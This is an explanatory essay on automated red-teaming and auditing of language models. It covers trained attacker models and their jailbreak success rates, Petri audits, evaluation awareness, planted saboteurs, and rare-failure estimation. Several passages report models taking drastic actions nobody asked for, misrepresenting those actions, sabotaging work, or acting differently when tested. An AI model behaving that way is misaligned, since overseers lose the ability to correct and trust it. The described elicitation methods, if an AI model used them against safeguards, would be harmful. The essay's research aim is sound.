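1. The researchers send ordinary prompts to the target and record its responses. They then reverse the pairs and train the investigator to predict the prompt from the response.
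2. The investigator writes several prompts for each desired response, and the researchers measure how likely each prompt makes that response. They then use direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from pairs of better and worse outputs, to make the investigator favour the better prompts.
3. The researchers repeat the second step several times, each time penalising prompts that the investigators from earlier rounds would have written. At the end they combine the investigators from all the rounds.

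The third step adapts the Frank-Wolfe algorithm, an optimisation method from 1956. Li and colleagues added it because some DPO runs collapsed onto one strategy, which was to ask the target to repeat the desired text. For a prompt x and a desired response y, the reward from the second round onwards is

log p(y | x) − λ × log q(x | y).

Here p(y | x) is the probability that the target responds to x with y, and q(x | y) is the probability that the earlier investigators would write x when given y. Suppose λ is 0.5. A request for repetition works well, with a log p of −5, but the earlier investigators write it often, so its log q is −20 and its reward is −5 + 10 = 5. A passage that leads naturally up to the desired text works less well, with a log p of −12, but the earlier investigators would almost never write it, so its log q is −60 and its reward is −12 + 30 = 18. Training therefore now favours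 the passage. Because the penalty depends on what the earlier investigators would probably write, it applies to a whole strategy and not only to the prompts they tried.

On passages of web text, later rounds did produce new strategies, such as opening with a table of relevant facts. The combined investigator's prompts worked less well on average than those of the investigator trained with DPO alone, but the best of several prompts worked better. Exploration helped because the researchers could try several prompts and keep the best.

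Li and colleagues also tested the method on 50 harmful requests from AdvBench, a standard collection, with Llama-3.1 8B as the target. Choosing from 25 candidate prompts per request, an investigator trained with only the first two steps succeeded on all 50. The full training procedure reached 98% with far more varied prompts, which had an entropy of 2.08 compared with 0.30. Li and colleagues note that their judge, based on GPT-4, produces some false positives.

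The attacks succeeded on 98% of the requests against the larger Llama-3.3 70B, but on only 26% against Claude 3.5 Sonnet and at most 28% against GPT-4o. Even these rates may partly reflect jailbreaks written by humans, because the investigator had learned from WildChat, a collection of real conversations that may include some. When the researchers used synthetic conversations instead, the investigator still succeeded on every request against Llama-3.1 8B, but on none against Claude and at most 8% against GPT-4o.

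For behaviours described in words, one model first writes a response that fits the description, and a second finds a prompt for that response. With this method, investigators got Llama-3.1 8B-Instruct to support 85% of 3,600 common misconceptions, again choosing from 25 prompts for each one. An investigator with only the first step of training reached 82%, so the later steps added little here. The same Llama model also judged the responses. The paper calls the 85% a hallucination rate, but few people would call one of its published examples a hallucination: the prompt is a first-person story about turning into a vampire, and the target continues the story.

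Such an investigator writes its prompt before seeing any of the target's responses. GPT-Red could test drafts on its target, but it needed an enormous amount of training. A general-purpose model with suitable instructions and tools can also adjust to the target's responses.

### A Petri audit from seed to score

Petri (Parallel Exploration Tool for Risky Interactions), which Anthropic released in October 2025, uses a general-purpose model as an auditor. An audit starts from a seed instruction, usually a short paragraph about what to investigate. In one example from Meridian Labs' *Petri Concepts*, the auditor plays a user who is near the start of a manic episode and doesn't realise it, and tests whether the target model will support the user's destructive plans.

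The auditor invents everything else. It writes the target's system message (the standing instructions a developer gives a model) and the user's first message, in which the user says they want to empty a savings account and drive to Nevada that night. In other audits, it also gives the target simulated tools, such as an email account, and makes up their results.

The auditor reads each response before writing the next message. If the target urges the user to talk to someone first, the auditor can roll the conversation back and try a softer version, such as a spontaneous road trip with no mention of savings. The abandoned branch is removed from the target's context but stays in the auditor's, so the auditor can compare the two responses. This resembles ProbeLLM's search tree, except that the auditor model, rather than a formula, decides when to persist and when to try something else.

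By default, an audit lasts up to 30 turns. A judge model then scores the transcript from 1 to 10 on dimensions such as sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). It also scores how realistic the scenario was and whether the auditor carried it out properly, because a botched audit is weak evidence about the target.

For Petri's first release, Anthropic ran 111 seeds on 14 models. Models acting as agents in fictional companies sometimes reported wrongdoing to outsiders without being asked. To find out why, the researchers changed one feature of the scenario at a time. Models reported less when their instructions gave them less freedom to act, when the company's leaders weren't complicit, and when the wrongdoing was less serious. But some models tried to report a company for putting sugar in candy. Anthropic suggests that they were following a familiar story more than trying to prevent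 harm. The researchers chose these hypotheses themselves, and Petri let them test each one with little effort.

### What the seeds decide

A seed sets where exploration begins, and the auditor mostly stays near it. The original 111 seeds covered deception, power-seeking, cooperation with harmful requests and other behaviours that the researchers already had in mind. In January 2026, Anthropic released version 2, which added 70 seeds for a total of 181. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) recommends writing new seeds by brainstorming broadly, drawing on real incidents, testing drafts on a few models and reading the transcripts.

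Two auditor models each ran all 181 seeds on every target, and three judges scored each transcript, giving 1,086 scores per target. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 did best overall. Grok 4 stood out for taking actions nobody had requested and then misrepresenting them when questioned.

The absolute scores mean little because they depend on how many seeds give the target a chance to misbehave, a number that Anthropic calls "largely arbitrary". Suppose 20 of the 181 seeds offer an opportunity to deceive, and a target averages 0.5 on those and 0 on the rest, on a scale from 0 to 1. Its overall deception score is about 0.055. Adding 20 more such seeds would raise the score to about 0.10, although the target hasn't changed. Comparing models on the same seeds is safer, but a different mix of seeds could still change how the models rank.

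Background material can also change an auditor's results. Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues (2026), in *Audit tools of the trade*, gave Petri's auditor transcripts of the target's behaviour on a related benchmark. In one pairing of auditor and target, the average score for reward hacking (cheating on impossible coding tasks) rose from 1.7 to 6.1 out of 10. Most of the effect remained when the auditor saw only the benchmark's abstract, so it had apparently learned more about how to invite cheating than about that particular target. The added material had no consistent effect on sycophancy or harmful compliance, so testers can't assume that more context makes an auditor better.

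Other work tries to automate the writing of seeds. *AlphaPetri* argues that handwritten seeds reflect their writers' expectations, and uses an evolutionary search to look for new seeds. Bloom, a companion tool described in Meridian Labs' *Petri Bloom*, saves work by generating scenarios from a description of a behaviour, but someone still has to specify the behaviour.

In May 2026, Anthropic released version 3 of Petri and handed its development to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit that builds evaluation tools, so that people would see its results as neutral. The concern about neutrality was reasonable because, in the first release, Anthropic had found that its own Claude Sonnet 4.5 behaved best, slightly ahead of GPT-5. Sonnet's tendency to speculate about whether it was being tested complicated that comparison.

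### Targets that notice the test

Test awareness, also called evaluation awareness, is a target's recognition that it is being tested, which may lead it to behave better than it would in real use. An auditor that has to invent a whole company, including its emails and software, will make mistakes that reveal the test.

Version 2 of Petri tried two ways to make targets less likely to suspect a test. Researchers gave the seeds more background and made their temptations less obvious, and a classifier sent implausible messages back to the auditor for rewriting. On Claude models, the two changes together reduced test awareness by a median of 47.3%. The new seeds alone reduced it by 21.7% and the classifier alone by 37.2%. These figures count only cases where the target wrote that it suspected a test.

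As a side effect of the remedies, several targets took fewer drastic actions on their own initiative. Anthropic read the transcripts and found that this was probably because some targets missed the opportunities to misbehave, which now came later and among more mundane material. A low score can therefore mean that a target declined to misbehave, recognised the test or didn't notice the opportunity.

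A stricter way to measure realism is to show the target one audit transcript and one from real use, and have it choose the more realistic one. A target that couldn't tell them apart would choose the audit half the time. Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, raised this rate from 4.6% to 32.8% by giving the auditor real system prompts, tool definitions and code. The targets' cheating rate didn't change significantly, which is some reassurance that the less realistic audits hadn't been badly misleading about cheating.

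In *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026) had a copy of the target model criticise the auditor's drafts and choose the most realistic one. The win rate rose from 10% to 26% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, but only from 1% to 6% for GPT-5.5. The same model chose the drafts and judged the final transcripts, so the gains partly reflect its own criteria for realism. This is less of a flaw than usual because the aim was to make audits that this model couldn't recognise.

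For about the same cost, the auditor could instead spread 235 turns over several branches. The worst behaviour found this way was more concerning than the worst from the refined audits, but it appeared in much less realistic branches. Ahlqvist and colleagues recommend more branches for finding as much misbehaviour as possible, because current models rarely seem to game such tests. They recommend more realism for testers who worry that a model is gaming the tests. A sensible compromise would be to search with many branches and then retest any misbehaviour under more realistic conditions.

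Such a repeat may fail for a reason other than test awareness, because making an audit more realistic also changes which failures it can reach. GPT-5.5's worst scores had come largely from drastic steps nobody had asked for, such as emailing a regulator. These steps depended on a contrived combination of documented wrongdoing, a blunt order to stand down and nobody to contact. The realistic audits didn't produce that combination, and GPT-5.5 raised its concerns inside the company instead. Sonnet 4.6 did worse in the realistic audits, because it more often went along with harmful requests that looked like routine work.

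Two other approaches reuse real material directly. Petri's Dish add-on runs the target inside a real coding agent's software. Ahlqvist and colleagues found that this raised Sonnet 4.6's win rate in coding audits from 9% to 21%. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) has the auditor continue the record of a real coding session, so the auditor has less to invent.

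### Looking for planted flaws

Researchers measure how well an auditor works by planting a flaw in a model and seeing whether the auditor finds it without being told what it is. Anthropic's *Auditing hidden objectives* describes the first such test, in which three of four human teams found a model's secret goal.

In July 2025, Anthropic gave the same model to an AI investigator with tools for chatting, searching the training data and reading the model's internal activity. The investigator found the goal in 13% of runs. It tended to exploit too much, fixating on its first hypothesis. When the researchers ran many investigators in parallel and had another agent combine their findings, the success rate rose to 42%.

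That is a large gain, but the combined success rate is still below the 50% chance that at least one of five independent runs would succeed. Either the investigators kept making the same mistakes or the agent that combined their findings didn't always recognise the right answer. The success rates may also overstate how well the method works, because the researchers had used this same game while developing the investigator. Searching the training data and reading the model's internal activity were key to winning the game, and outside testers usually can't do either.

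Anthropic built a second agent to search broadly, holding hundreds of conversations in parallel without a specified behaviour to look for. It found seven of ten planted behaviours, but a person then had to review the many suspicious transcripts it produced. A third agent wrote tests for behaviours that researchers had named, and in 88% of runs its test could distinguish models with the behaviour from models without it. The 88% and the 13% measure very different tasks, because testing a stated hypothesis is much easier than thinking of the right one.

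Human readers were still clearly needed in January 2026, when Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, trained three models to sabotage Anthropic's work and mixed them with two harmless ones. A researcher using Anthropic's internal version of Petri identified all five correctly within two hours, while the agent's report and average scores identified only one saboteur.

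The agent had usually flagged sabotage by the other two correctly in individual transcripts, but it lost track of these among roughly 2,100 others, many of which showed milder misbehaviour. If ten transcripts out of 2,100 score 10 instead of 2, the average rises by less than 0.04. The researcher succeeded by reading the transcripts with the highest scores. The saboteurs hadn't learned to hide, so the result doesn't show that the method would catch one that had learned to.

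### Which tools helped on AuditBench

AuditBench's 56 models allow a broader comparison. Sheshadri and colleagues planted each behaviour by training on either example conversations or synthetic documents that described it. They then trained the models not to confess, using a milder or a stronger method.

Their investigator, a small model called Claude Haiku 4.5, keeps a research log and a list of candidate behaviours. At the end it makes up to ten guesses, and a run counts as a success if any of them is right. This is generous, because a real tester would still have to find out which of the ten was true. The investigator could always chat with the target, and most set-ups added one more tool:

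| Extra tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Text completion with a helper model | 58.0% |
| User sampling with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Prefilling with a helper model | 51.6% |
| None | 35.5% |
| Any of these three tools without a helper | 34.5–35.0% |
| Summaries of Petri audits | 30.9% |
| Honesty steering | 22.3% |

In text completion, the target continues plain text outside any conversation. In user sampling, the target writes the user's next message. Prefilling means writing the first words of the target's response for it. None of these three techniques helped until a second model generated many varied prompts for them. The second model made up for an investigator that explored too little on its own. In two thirds of the runs where text completion was available, the investigator never used it.

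User sampling worked especially well on models that gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic. When these targets wrote messages as the user, they often claimed to work at Anthropic. The investigator formed a hypothesis from this and tested it by comparing how the target treated people from different companies. When the targets had the milder training against confession, the investigator found the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one such model and 14 of 16 on another. It rarely found the behaviour without user sampling.

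Other tools misled the investigator. After reading Petri's summaries, it questioned the target only about a third as often, and in half of those runs it tested ideas taken from Petri, such as self-preservation. It found that a model deferred to mistaken users in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 without Petri, but it found excessive concern for animal welfare in only 37 runs, down from 60. Petri's default seeds focus on sabotage and similar high-stakes scenarios, so they were a poor guide to most of the planted behaviours. Honesty steering, which alters the target's internal activity to make it more honest, often made targets claim faults they didn't have.

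Sometimes the investigator drew the wrong conclusion from good evidence. One model's planted behaviour was to become more enthusiastic as conversations went on. Petri's summaries described this clearly, but the investigator mistook it for sycophancy.

### Planted and natural flaws

Planted flaws are probably easier to find than natural ones. A narrow round of extra training changes a small part of the model and can leave clear traces. Text completion found over 80% of the behaviours planted through synthetic documents, probably because the targets could reproduce something like those documents. A flaw that developed by accident doesn't come from such documents. When models were instead trained on example conversations and given the stronger training against confession, no tool improved on plain chat by more than about two percentage points.

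But planted flaws can also be harder to find than ordinary ones. AuditBench's models were trained not to confess their flaws, while most ordinary flaws have no such protection. Some planted flaws may also be too weak to find. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, screened 13 of the smaller AuditBench models and found that only seven clearly showed their planted behaviour. Finding nothing in the other six may therefore not reflect a weakness in the investigator. This problem probably affects Sheshadri and colleagues' success rates less, because those rates come from larger models in which they had confirmed every behaviour.

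Success on planted flaws is therefore more useful for judging which tools work than for predicting how many natural flaws an audit will catch. The breadth agent also found natural behaviours, including Claude 4 models' tendency to drift into spiritual language, but nobody knows how many it missed.

Kane and colleagues also propose a way to check a hypothesis when the auditor can't guess what triggers the behaviour. They train a small part of the target on blatant examples of the suspected behaviour. If the target already has the behaviour in some hidden form, it should learn to show it more readily. The WeirdChat search had found that Qwen3.6-35B-A3B sometimes claims to have run code when it hasn't, but the researchers' ordinary test prompts didn't elicit this. Training 5% of the adjustable parameters produced the behaviour 64% as strongly as full training did. The same treatment produced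 no sign of angry outbursts or recommendations of hard drugs, which WeirdChat had looked for and not found. The method hasn't yet been tested alongside others in a realistic audit, and the auditor still has to think of the behaviour before testing for it.

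## Finding rare failures and estimating what was missed

Even an investigator with the right hypothesis can miss a behaviour that the target rarely shows. If a target fails in 1 of every 10,000 responses to a prompt, the chance of seeing at least one failure in 1,000 samples is 1 − 0.9999^1,000, or about 10%. To raise that chance to 95%, the investigator needs about 30,000 samples.

Finding no failures in 1,000 samples therefore proves little. Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, apply a standard statistical formula, the Clopper–Pearson interval, to this situation. If n independent samples contain no failures, then at 95% confidence the true failure rate lies between zero and

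1 − 0.025^(1/n).

With 1,000 samples, the upper limit is about 0.37%, or 1 in 270. That is 37 times the failure rate in the example.

Such rare failures seem to be widespread. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, sent 313 plainly harmful requests to five small models trained to refuse them. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose its most likely next token, it answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully. When the researchers sampled 10,000 responses to each request, it answered 74% of them harmfully at least once. For Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%. False alarms may account for part of the increase, because a judge that wrongly flagged 1 in 10,000 harmless responses would flag at least one response to 63% of requests even if every response were harmless. Olmo's much lower figure suggests that the judge's error rate was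 usually lower than that.

Rare failures also leave an attacker with almost nothing to learn from. If each attack succeeds once in 10,000 tries, none of the 16 attacks in a GRPO group will succeed 99.8% of the time. The attacker needs a reward that starts rising before the first attack succeeds.

### Borrowing failures from a second model

In June 2025, the nonprofit research lab Transluce proposed such a reward, called the propensity bound. The tester samples responses from a second model, the proposal, which shows the behaviour more readily than the target does. The proposal might be a copy of the target with weakened refusals. The reward corrects for how much less likely the target is to give the same response.

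For a given prompt, let p(y) be the probability that the target gives response y, and q(y) the probability that the proposal does. A judge gives each response a score S(y), which is 0 if the response fully shows the behaviour and negative otherwise. With a positive weight λ, the quantity e^(λS) is 1 for a full example of the behaviour and close to 0 for a response without it. Its average over the target's responses, A, is then roughly the probability of the behaviour, with some credit for partial cases. The bound follows in three steps:

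1. Write the average as a sum over all possible responses: A = Σ p(y) × e^(λS(y)).
2. Multiply and divide each term by q(y): A = Σ q(y) × [p(y)/q(y)] × e^(λS(y)). This is now an average over the proposal's responses, so the tester can estimate it without waiting for the target to fail.
3. Take logarithms. The logarithm of an average is never smaller than the average of the logarithms, so

log A ≥ average over the proposal's responses of [λS(y) + log p(y) − log q(y)].

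The right-hand side is the propensity bound. *Discovering Jailbreaks via Curriculum of Models* (2026) uses the expression in brackets, calculated for one sampled response, as the attacker's reward.

Suppose the proposal always shows the behaviour fully, so S is 0. If log p − log q averages −9.2 for some prompt, the target shows the behaviour at least e^(−9.2) of the time, or about 1 in 10,000. The attacker rewords the prompt and the average rises to −6.9, which raises the minimum to about 1 in 1,000. Neither prompt is likely to produce a failure in 16 tries, but the reward has gone up by 2.3, so the attacker can tell the new wording is better.

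The bound is exact only if the proposal gives the same failing responses as the target, in the same proportions. If the proposal's failures use wording the target would never produce, log p is very low and the bound falls far below the truth, so a low bound is not evidence that a behaviour is rare. The reward for a single response is also noisy, since only the average is a lower bound.

According to Transluce's summary in 3Blue1Brown's *3b1b Talent*, attackers trained with the bound found previously unknown behaviours in Llama 3.1 and 4, Qwen 2.5 and DeepSeek-V3. Some models encouraged self-harm in response to ordinary-seeming prompts. In a case Schwettmann describes in *Scalable Oversight and Understanding*, the attacker wrote as an anxious, depressed user asking for advice, and Qwen recommended a specific self-injury. A benchmark of harmful requests would miss this failure because the user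 hadn't requested anything harmful. But the attacker starts from a written rubric for the behaviour, so it mainly discovers situations in which a named behaviour occurs. Schwettmann adds that such searches don't show how likely those situations are in real use.

The bound doesn't always rescue a search. As a reward for finding jailbreaks, it gave mixed results in *Discovering Jailbreaks via Curriculum of Models*.

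### From a signal to a probability

To estimate how often the target fails, a tester can stop at the second step of the derivation. Instead of taking logarithms, they average the weights p(y)/q(y) over all responses, counting the weight as zero for any response that isn't a failure. This method, called importance sampling, gives the right answer on average.

For example, suppose the target fails on 1 in 10,000 responses and the proposal fails on half, with the same kinds of failure in the same proportions. Each failing response then has a weight of 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002. In 1,000 samples from the proposal, about 500 fail, so the estimated failure rate is about 500 × 0.0002 / 1,000 = 0.0001, the target's actual rate.

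Angell and colleagues made their proposals by changing the target's internal activity so that harmful responses became more likely. They needed only a tenth to a twentieth as many samples to match the estimates from ordinary sampling, and could estimate rates of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples. They also found that innocent rewording of a request could change its failure rate by several orders of magnitude, so a precise estimate for one prompt is a poor guide to how the target handles similar ones.

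The method's main weakness is under-coverage, where the proposal seldom produces some of the target's failures. Suppose the target has two kinds of failure, each occurring in 1 in 20,000 responses. The proposal produces the first kind half the time and the second once in a million. A sample of 1,000 will almost certainly contain only the first kind, so the estimate will be half the true rate. If a failure of the second kind turns up, its weight is 50 and the estimate jumps to about 5%, roughly 500 times the true rate. This is a serious problem for a search from scratch, since testers build the proposal around the failures they know about.

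In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) train the proposal to make the event more likely while limiting how unstable the weights become. They tested the method on more than 300 events, some as rare as one in a billion. For one family of events with probabilities below 1 in 10 million, it was over 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling, even with training included. The 95th-percentile error on GPT-2 still averaged 1.2 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 16. The models were small, and the researchers chose events whose true probabilities they could check, such as the appearance of particular tokens. It is not yet known whether the method works as well for harmful behaviour in a large model.

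Nazeri and colleagues avoid the instability by calculating only a minimum failure rate. Their search steers the target towards harmful responses, then adds up the target's own probabilities of writing the ones it finds. If these total 0.00002, the target must fail at least that often on this prompt, however badly the search was steered. To make the total larger, the method counts every continuation of a harmful opening as harmful. This includes responses that begin badly and then correct themselves, so the guarantee depends on how the judge treats such cases.

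### Exaggerating what training changed

All of these methods need a description of the failure. Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification*, published in 2025 by an interpretability company, proposes a way to sample rare behaviour without one. It compares a model before and after a stage of training. At each step, both versions give every possible next token a score, called a logit, and the method exaggerates the difference:

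amplified score = score after + α × (score after − score before)

Here α is a positive number that sets the strength of the amplification. The program picks the next token using the amplified scores, adds it to the text and repeats.

Suppose there are only two possible next words. The harmless one scores 5 both before and after training, while the harmful one rises from −4 to −2. The trained model picks the harmful word about once in 1,100 tries. Amplification with α = 1 raises the harmful word's score to 0, so the amplified model picks it about once in 150 tries. If a harmful response depends on several such words, the increases multiply.

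Goodfire tried this on three small models:

| Model | Failure | Ordinary sampling | Amplified sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B, trained on medical advice of which 5% was bad | Harmful answer to an unrelated question | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 30 |
| OLMo 2 1B, 5% of the way through a stage of training | Agreeing to make a hurtful remark | 0 in 50,000 | 1 in 25 |
| A model trained to repeat a hostile phrase after a secret trigger | Producing the phrase without the trigger | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 50 |

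The OLMo result is the most interesting because it gave early warning. The amplified model revealed a tendency to comply with the request after only 5% of the training stage, and by the end of the stage the ordinary model complied in 1 of 100 samples. But amplification exaggerated the problem. The researchers set α to 20, which multiplies the change in scores by 21. If scores changed steadily during training, multiplying the first 5% of the change by 21 would roughly reproduce the full change, yet the amplified model complied four times as often as the finished one. Goodfire says the method detects behaviours but doesn't measure how common they are.

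The method's main attraction is that its sampling needs no definition of failure, but the experiments also don't quite test this, because the researchers knew in each case what to count. Someone using the method on an unfamiliar model would have to read the amplified responses and notice what was wrong. The method can't amplify a flaw that both versions share equally, because the difference in scores is zero.

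Anthropic's *A “diff” tool for AI* (2026) also supports comparing models, arguing that human-written tests cover only the risks their writers have already thought of. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* also amplifies differences in next-token scores to look for hidden behaviour in fine-tuned models. *Probing Reasoning Flaws and Safety Hierarchies with Chain-of-Thought Difference Amplification* compares outputs that follow two contrasting lines of reasoning.

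*BLOOM-WILT* needs only one model, but it also needs a description of the behaviour. It mixes the target's ordinary next-token probabilities with those the same model gives when instructed to show the behaviour, and excludes tokens whose ordinary probability is too low. In tests for encouragement of self-harm by Qwen3.5-4B, the judge's average score rose from 51% to 100%. The tokens in these responses were on average at least as probable as those from ordinary sampling, which the paper takes as a sign that the model could really have produced the responses.

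A response made mostly of probable tokens can still be very rare. If ten of its tokens each have a probability of 10%, the target would produce all ten only once in 10 billion tries. Testers should therefore estimate how often the unmodified target shows the behaviour before deciding how much it matters.

### Forecasting failures at scale

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues predict whether a failure that never appeared in testing will appear after release. They use each prompt's elicitation probability, the chance that a response to it shows the failure. A few prompts usually have much higher probabilities than the rest, and a larger set is likely to contain prompts with even higher probabilities.

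The forecast assumes a regular pattern among the highest probabilities. Each time the number of prompts grows tenfold, the negative logarithm of the highest elicitation probability shrinks by the same factor. In this made-up example, the factor is two thirds:

| Number of prompts | Negative logarithm (base 10) | Highest elicitation probability |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 | 4 | 1 in 10,000 |
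| 10,000 (forecast) | 2.67 | about 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 1.78 | about 1 in 60 |

To estimate the factor, Jones and colleagues convert each probability p to the score −log(−log p). Among the highest scores, if we plot the logarithm of the share of prompts above each score against the score itself, the points should fall roughly on a straight line. They fit this line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it to higher scores.

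They tried this on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, using 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten 72% of the time. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been very far off. A simpler method that fitted a curve to all the scores had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude. It also underestimated the risk, which is the more dangerous mistake, 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the main method.

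Most of these tests measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, which is quick to calculate but leaves out other ways of giving the same information. A smaller test sampled whole responses from Claude 3.5 Haiku and found an encouraging average error of only 0.17 orders of magnitude. However, the probabilities in that test were large enough to measure with a few hundred samples, which left less room for error. Importance sampling could make broader tests of whole responses practical.

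The forecasts can also help divide a search budget. Jones and colleagues used them to choose between a cheap attacker model and a better one that cost 10 to 100 times as much per prompt. Using the forecasts, they picked the right attacker 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always picking the one that won more often. Their accuracy rose to 79% when the attackers' results differed by a factor of more than 100.

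All of this assumes that the test prompts come from the same source as later prompts. That assumption fails when attackers change their approach after seeing the target's responses, or when users start using a model for something new.

### Counting the modes seen once

A forecast also requires the tester to name the behaviour in advance. To estimate how likely a search is to turn up failure modes they haven't named, testers could look at how often it finds the same modes again. Suppose they have sorted 200 failure cases into modes, and 24 of the modes contain only one case. The Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next failure case belongs to a new mode is then 24/200, or 12%.

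Of the 200 cases, 24 (12%) are the only example of their failure mode. Only these cases would have shown a new mode to someone who had already seen the other 199, so the next case should show a new mode about 12% of the time.

Software testers use the same estimate for undiscovered bugs. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) and *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) use it to analyse facts that language models invent. No red-teaming study appears to have applied it to failure modes, though the arithmetic does not rule this out.

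The 12% is the estimated chance that the next failure case belongs to an undiscovered mode, not the share of modes still undiscovered. There could be a dozen such modes that each account for 1% of failures, or 1,200 that each account for 0.01%, and coverage, the share of modes already found, would differ greatly between the two. The estimate is also uncertain with only 200 cases. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* gives a guarantee that, at 95% confidence, the estimate is within about 36 percentage points of the true chance for 200 cases and within about 5 points for 10,000. The guarantee has to hold for any mix of modes, so the usual error is smaller.

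The estimate of what was missed also depends on how testers group the failures. For example, many of the failures that ProbeLLM found did not fit into any group. If each of these was a separate mode, the search had barely begun to find the same modes again and many more may have remained, but if they were stray examples of modes already found, there may have been few left to discover.

The calculation also requires every case to come independently from the same sampling process, but nearly all red-teaming searches change as they go, so the estimate can depend more on the attacker than on the target. An attacker that keeps using the same three strategies will produce hundreds of cases with no mode seen only once, which makes the estimate zero. An attacker rewarded for novelty avoids repeating itself, so most of its modes may occur once and the estimate may approach 100%.

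One remedy is to stop training the attacker, draw a fresh set of prompts from it and calculate the estimate from those alone. Another is to keep separate estimates for sources that don't change. *Optimal discovery with probabilistic expert advice* (2012) does this, using Good–Turing estimates to decide which source to query next. In red-teaming, each source could be a family of prompts. Suppose 100 queries to family A produced 40 failures of a single mode, while 20 queries to family B produced two failures of two different modes. No mode has appeared exactly once in A, so the estimated chance that its next query produces a new one is zero. Two modes have appeared once in B, so its estimate is 2/20, or 10%. A planner looking for new modes would therefore choose B, even though one that counted successes would choose A.

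### When a search stops finding anything new

Testers can also estimate how many modes they missed by comparing two separate searches. Suppose one finds 20 modes and the other finds 15, with 10 in common. The second search found half of the first one's modes. If it also found half of all modes, there are about 30 in total, and the two searches, which together found 25, missed about five. Ecologists estimate animal populations in the same way, by marking the animals they catch and counting how many marked ones turn up in a second catch.

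The result is too optimistic if both searches find the same easy failures and miss the same hard ones. This is likely when they share an attacker model, a judge or a list of harms.

A search can also stall because it has exhausted its own methods. In the Rainbow Teaming experiments, for example, the old prompts no longer broke a retrained model, but a new search did. Chowdhury and colleagues resampled responses to estimate how often each behaviour in the WeirdChat catalogue occurs, but such rates cannot show how many behaviours are missing from the catalogue. *BLOOM-WILT* acknowledges that scenarios the auditor model can't generate go unaudited.

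A search that finds no failures supports a definite conclusion only about the process that generated its prompts. If a tester stops training an attacker, draws 3,000 independent prompts from it and sees no failures, the attacker's success rate against that target is probably below about 0.12%, as measured by the judge used. If the attacker writes only in English, this limit doesn't apply to requests in Chinese, such as those that led Claude Sonnet 4 to reminisce about a childhood in China. Another 3 million English prompts with no failures would lower the limit about a thousandfold, but it still wouldn't cover requests in Chinese.

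## What the searches have found about model weaknesses

Many red-teaming papers publish a success rate and a handful of examples, which reveal little about what is wrong with a model. In July 2026, Transluce released WeirdChat, a public catalogue of model failures. Chowdhury and colleagues used automated search to collect over 1,300 patterns of unexpected behaviour, with more than 175,000 transcripts. The patterns come from six recent models with downloadable weights: DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Gemma 4 31B, Inkling, Nemotron 3 Ultra and two versions of Qwen3.6.

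### A catalogue of odd behaviour

Some entries are merely odd, such as a model making up a name for the user, or DeepSeek-V4-Flash answering an English question about ethics in Russian. Others are dangerous. When a user asked for a symbolic way to seal a friendship, Nemotron 3 Ultra gave physically dangerous instructions. One of the Qwen models gave life-threatening advice to a seriously ill user who wanted to ease the burden on their family. Inkling made a sexual advance to someone who asked how to clean kitchen tiles. None of these users had asked for anything improper, and each had sent only one message.

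In one search method, the researchers used a model's internals to evolve prompts towards a chosen behaviour. In the other, they generated and tested a very large number of prompts. With both, they looked for behaviours in areas chosen beforehand, such as harmful advice, misinformation and false claims about what the model had done.

Gemma 4 31B judged the responses using a rubric of yes-or-no questions for each behaviour. The searches exploited gaps in the rubrics, so the researchers corrected each one in rounds. A person read transcripts that the search had found and labelled whether each showed the behaviour. Where the judge disagreed, a language model rewrote the rubric to fit the person's labels, and the rounds continued until the judge and the person agreed consistently. This is a sensible use of a search's tendency to exploit its judge, since the search supplies the hard cases. But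 people read only transcripts that the search had found, so the process was better suited to removing false alarms than to finding failures that the judge had missed. Gemma 4 31B was also one of the six targets, and it may have been lenient towards its own habits.

The researchers then grouped similar prompts into patterns and sampled many new responses to estimate how often each behaviour occurs. The new samples matter because a large search will keep some prompts that worked only by luck. Suppose a search tries 100,000 prompts once each, and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of producing a failure. About ten prompts will produce one. If the researchers sampled 100 new responses to each of those ten, they would probably see no further failures.

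In WeirdChat, the estimated rate of bad responses ranges from about 1% to nearly 100%. Even 1% is far too high to be a fluke of this kind. If 10,000 people sent a message with that rate, about 100 would get the bad response.

The 1,300 patterns are not 1,300 separate weaknesses, however, because each pattern is a group of similar prompts, and one underlying fault could produce dozens of these groups. For example, the catalogue lists claiming to have a physical body separately from denying being an AI, but both could come from a single tendency to talk like a person. Counting the weaknesses would require knowing their causes, and Chowdhury and colleagues say they don't yet have good explanations for cases like the switch to Russian.

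### Failures set off by incidental features

Murray and colleagues attribute some failures of this kind to what they call *chunky post-training*. Post-training turns a model that only continues text into an assistant. Developers assemble the data for it from many separate datasets, or chunks, each meant to teach a particular behaviour. If the prompts in one chunk happen to share some other feature, such as formal wording, the model may learn to produce that chunk's behaviour whenever the feature appears.

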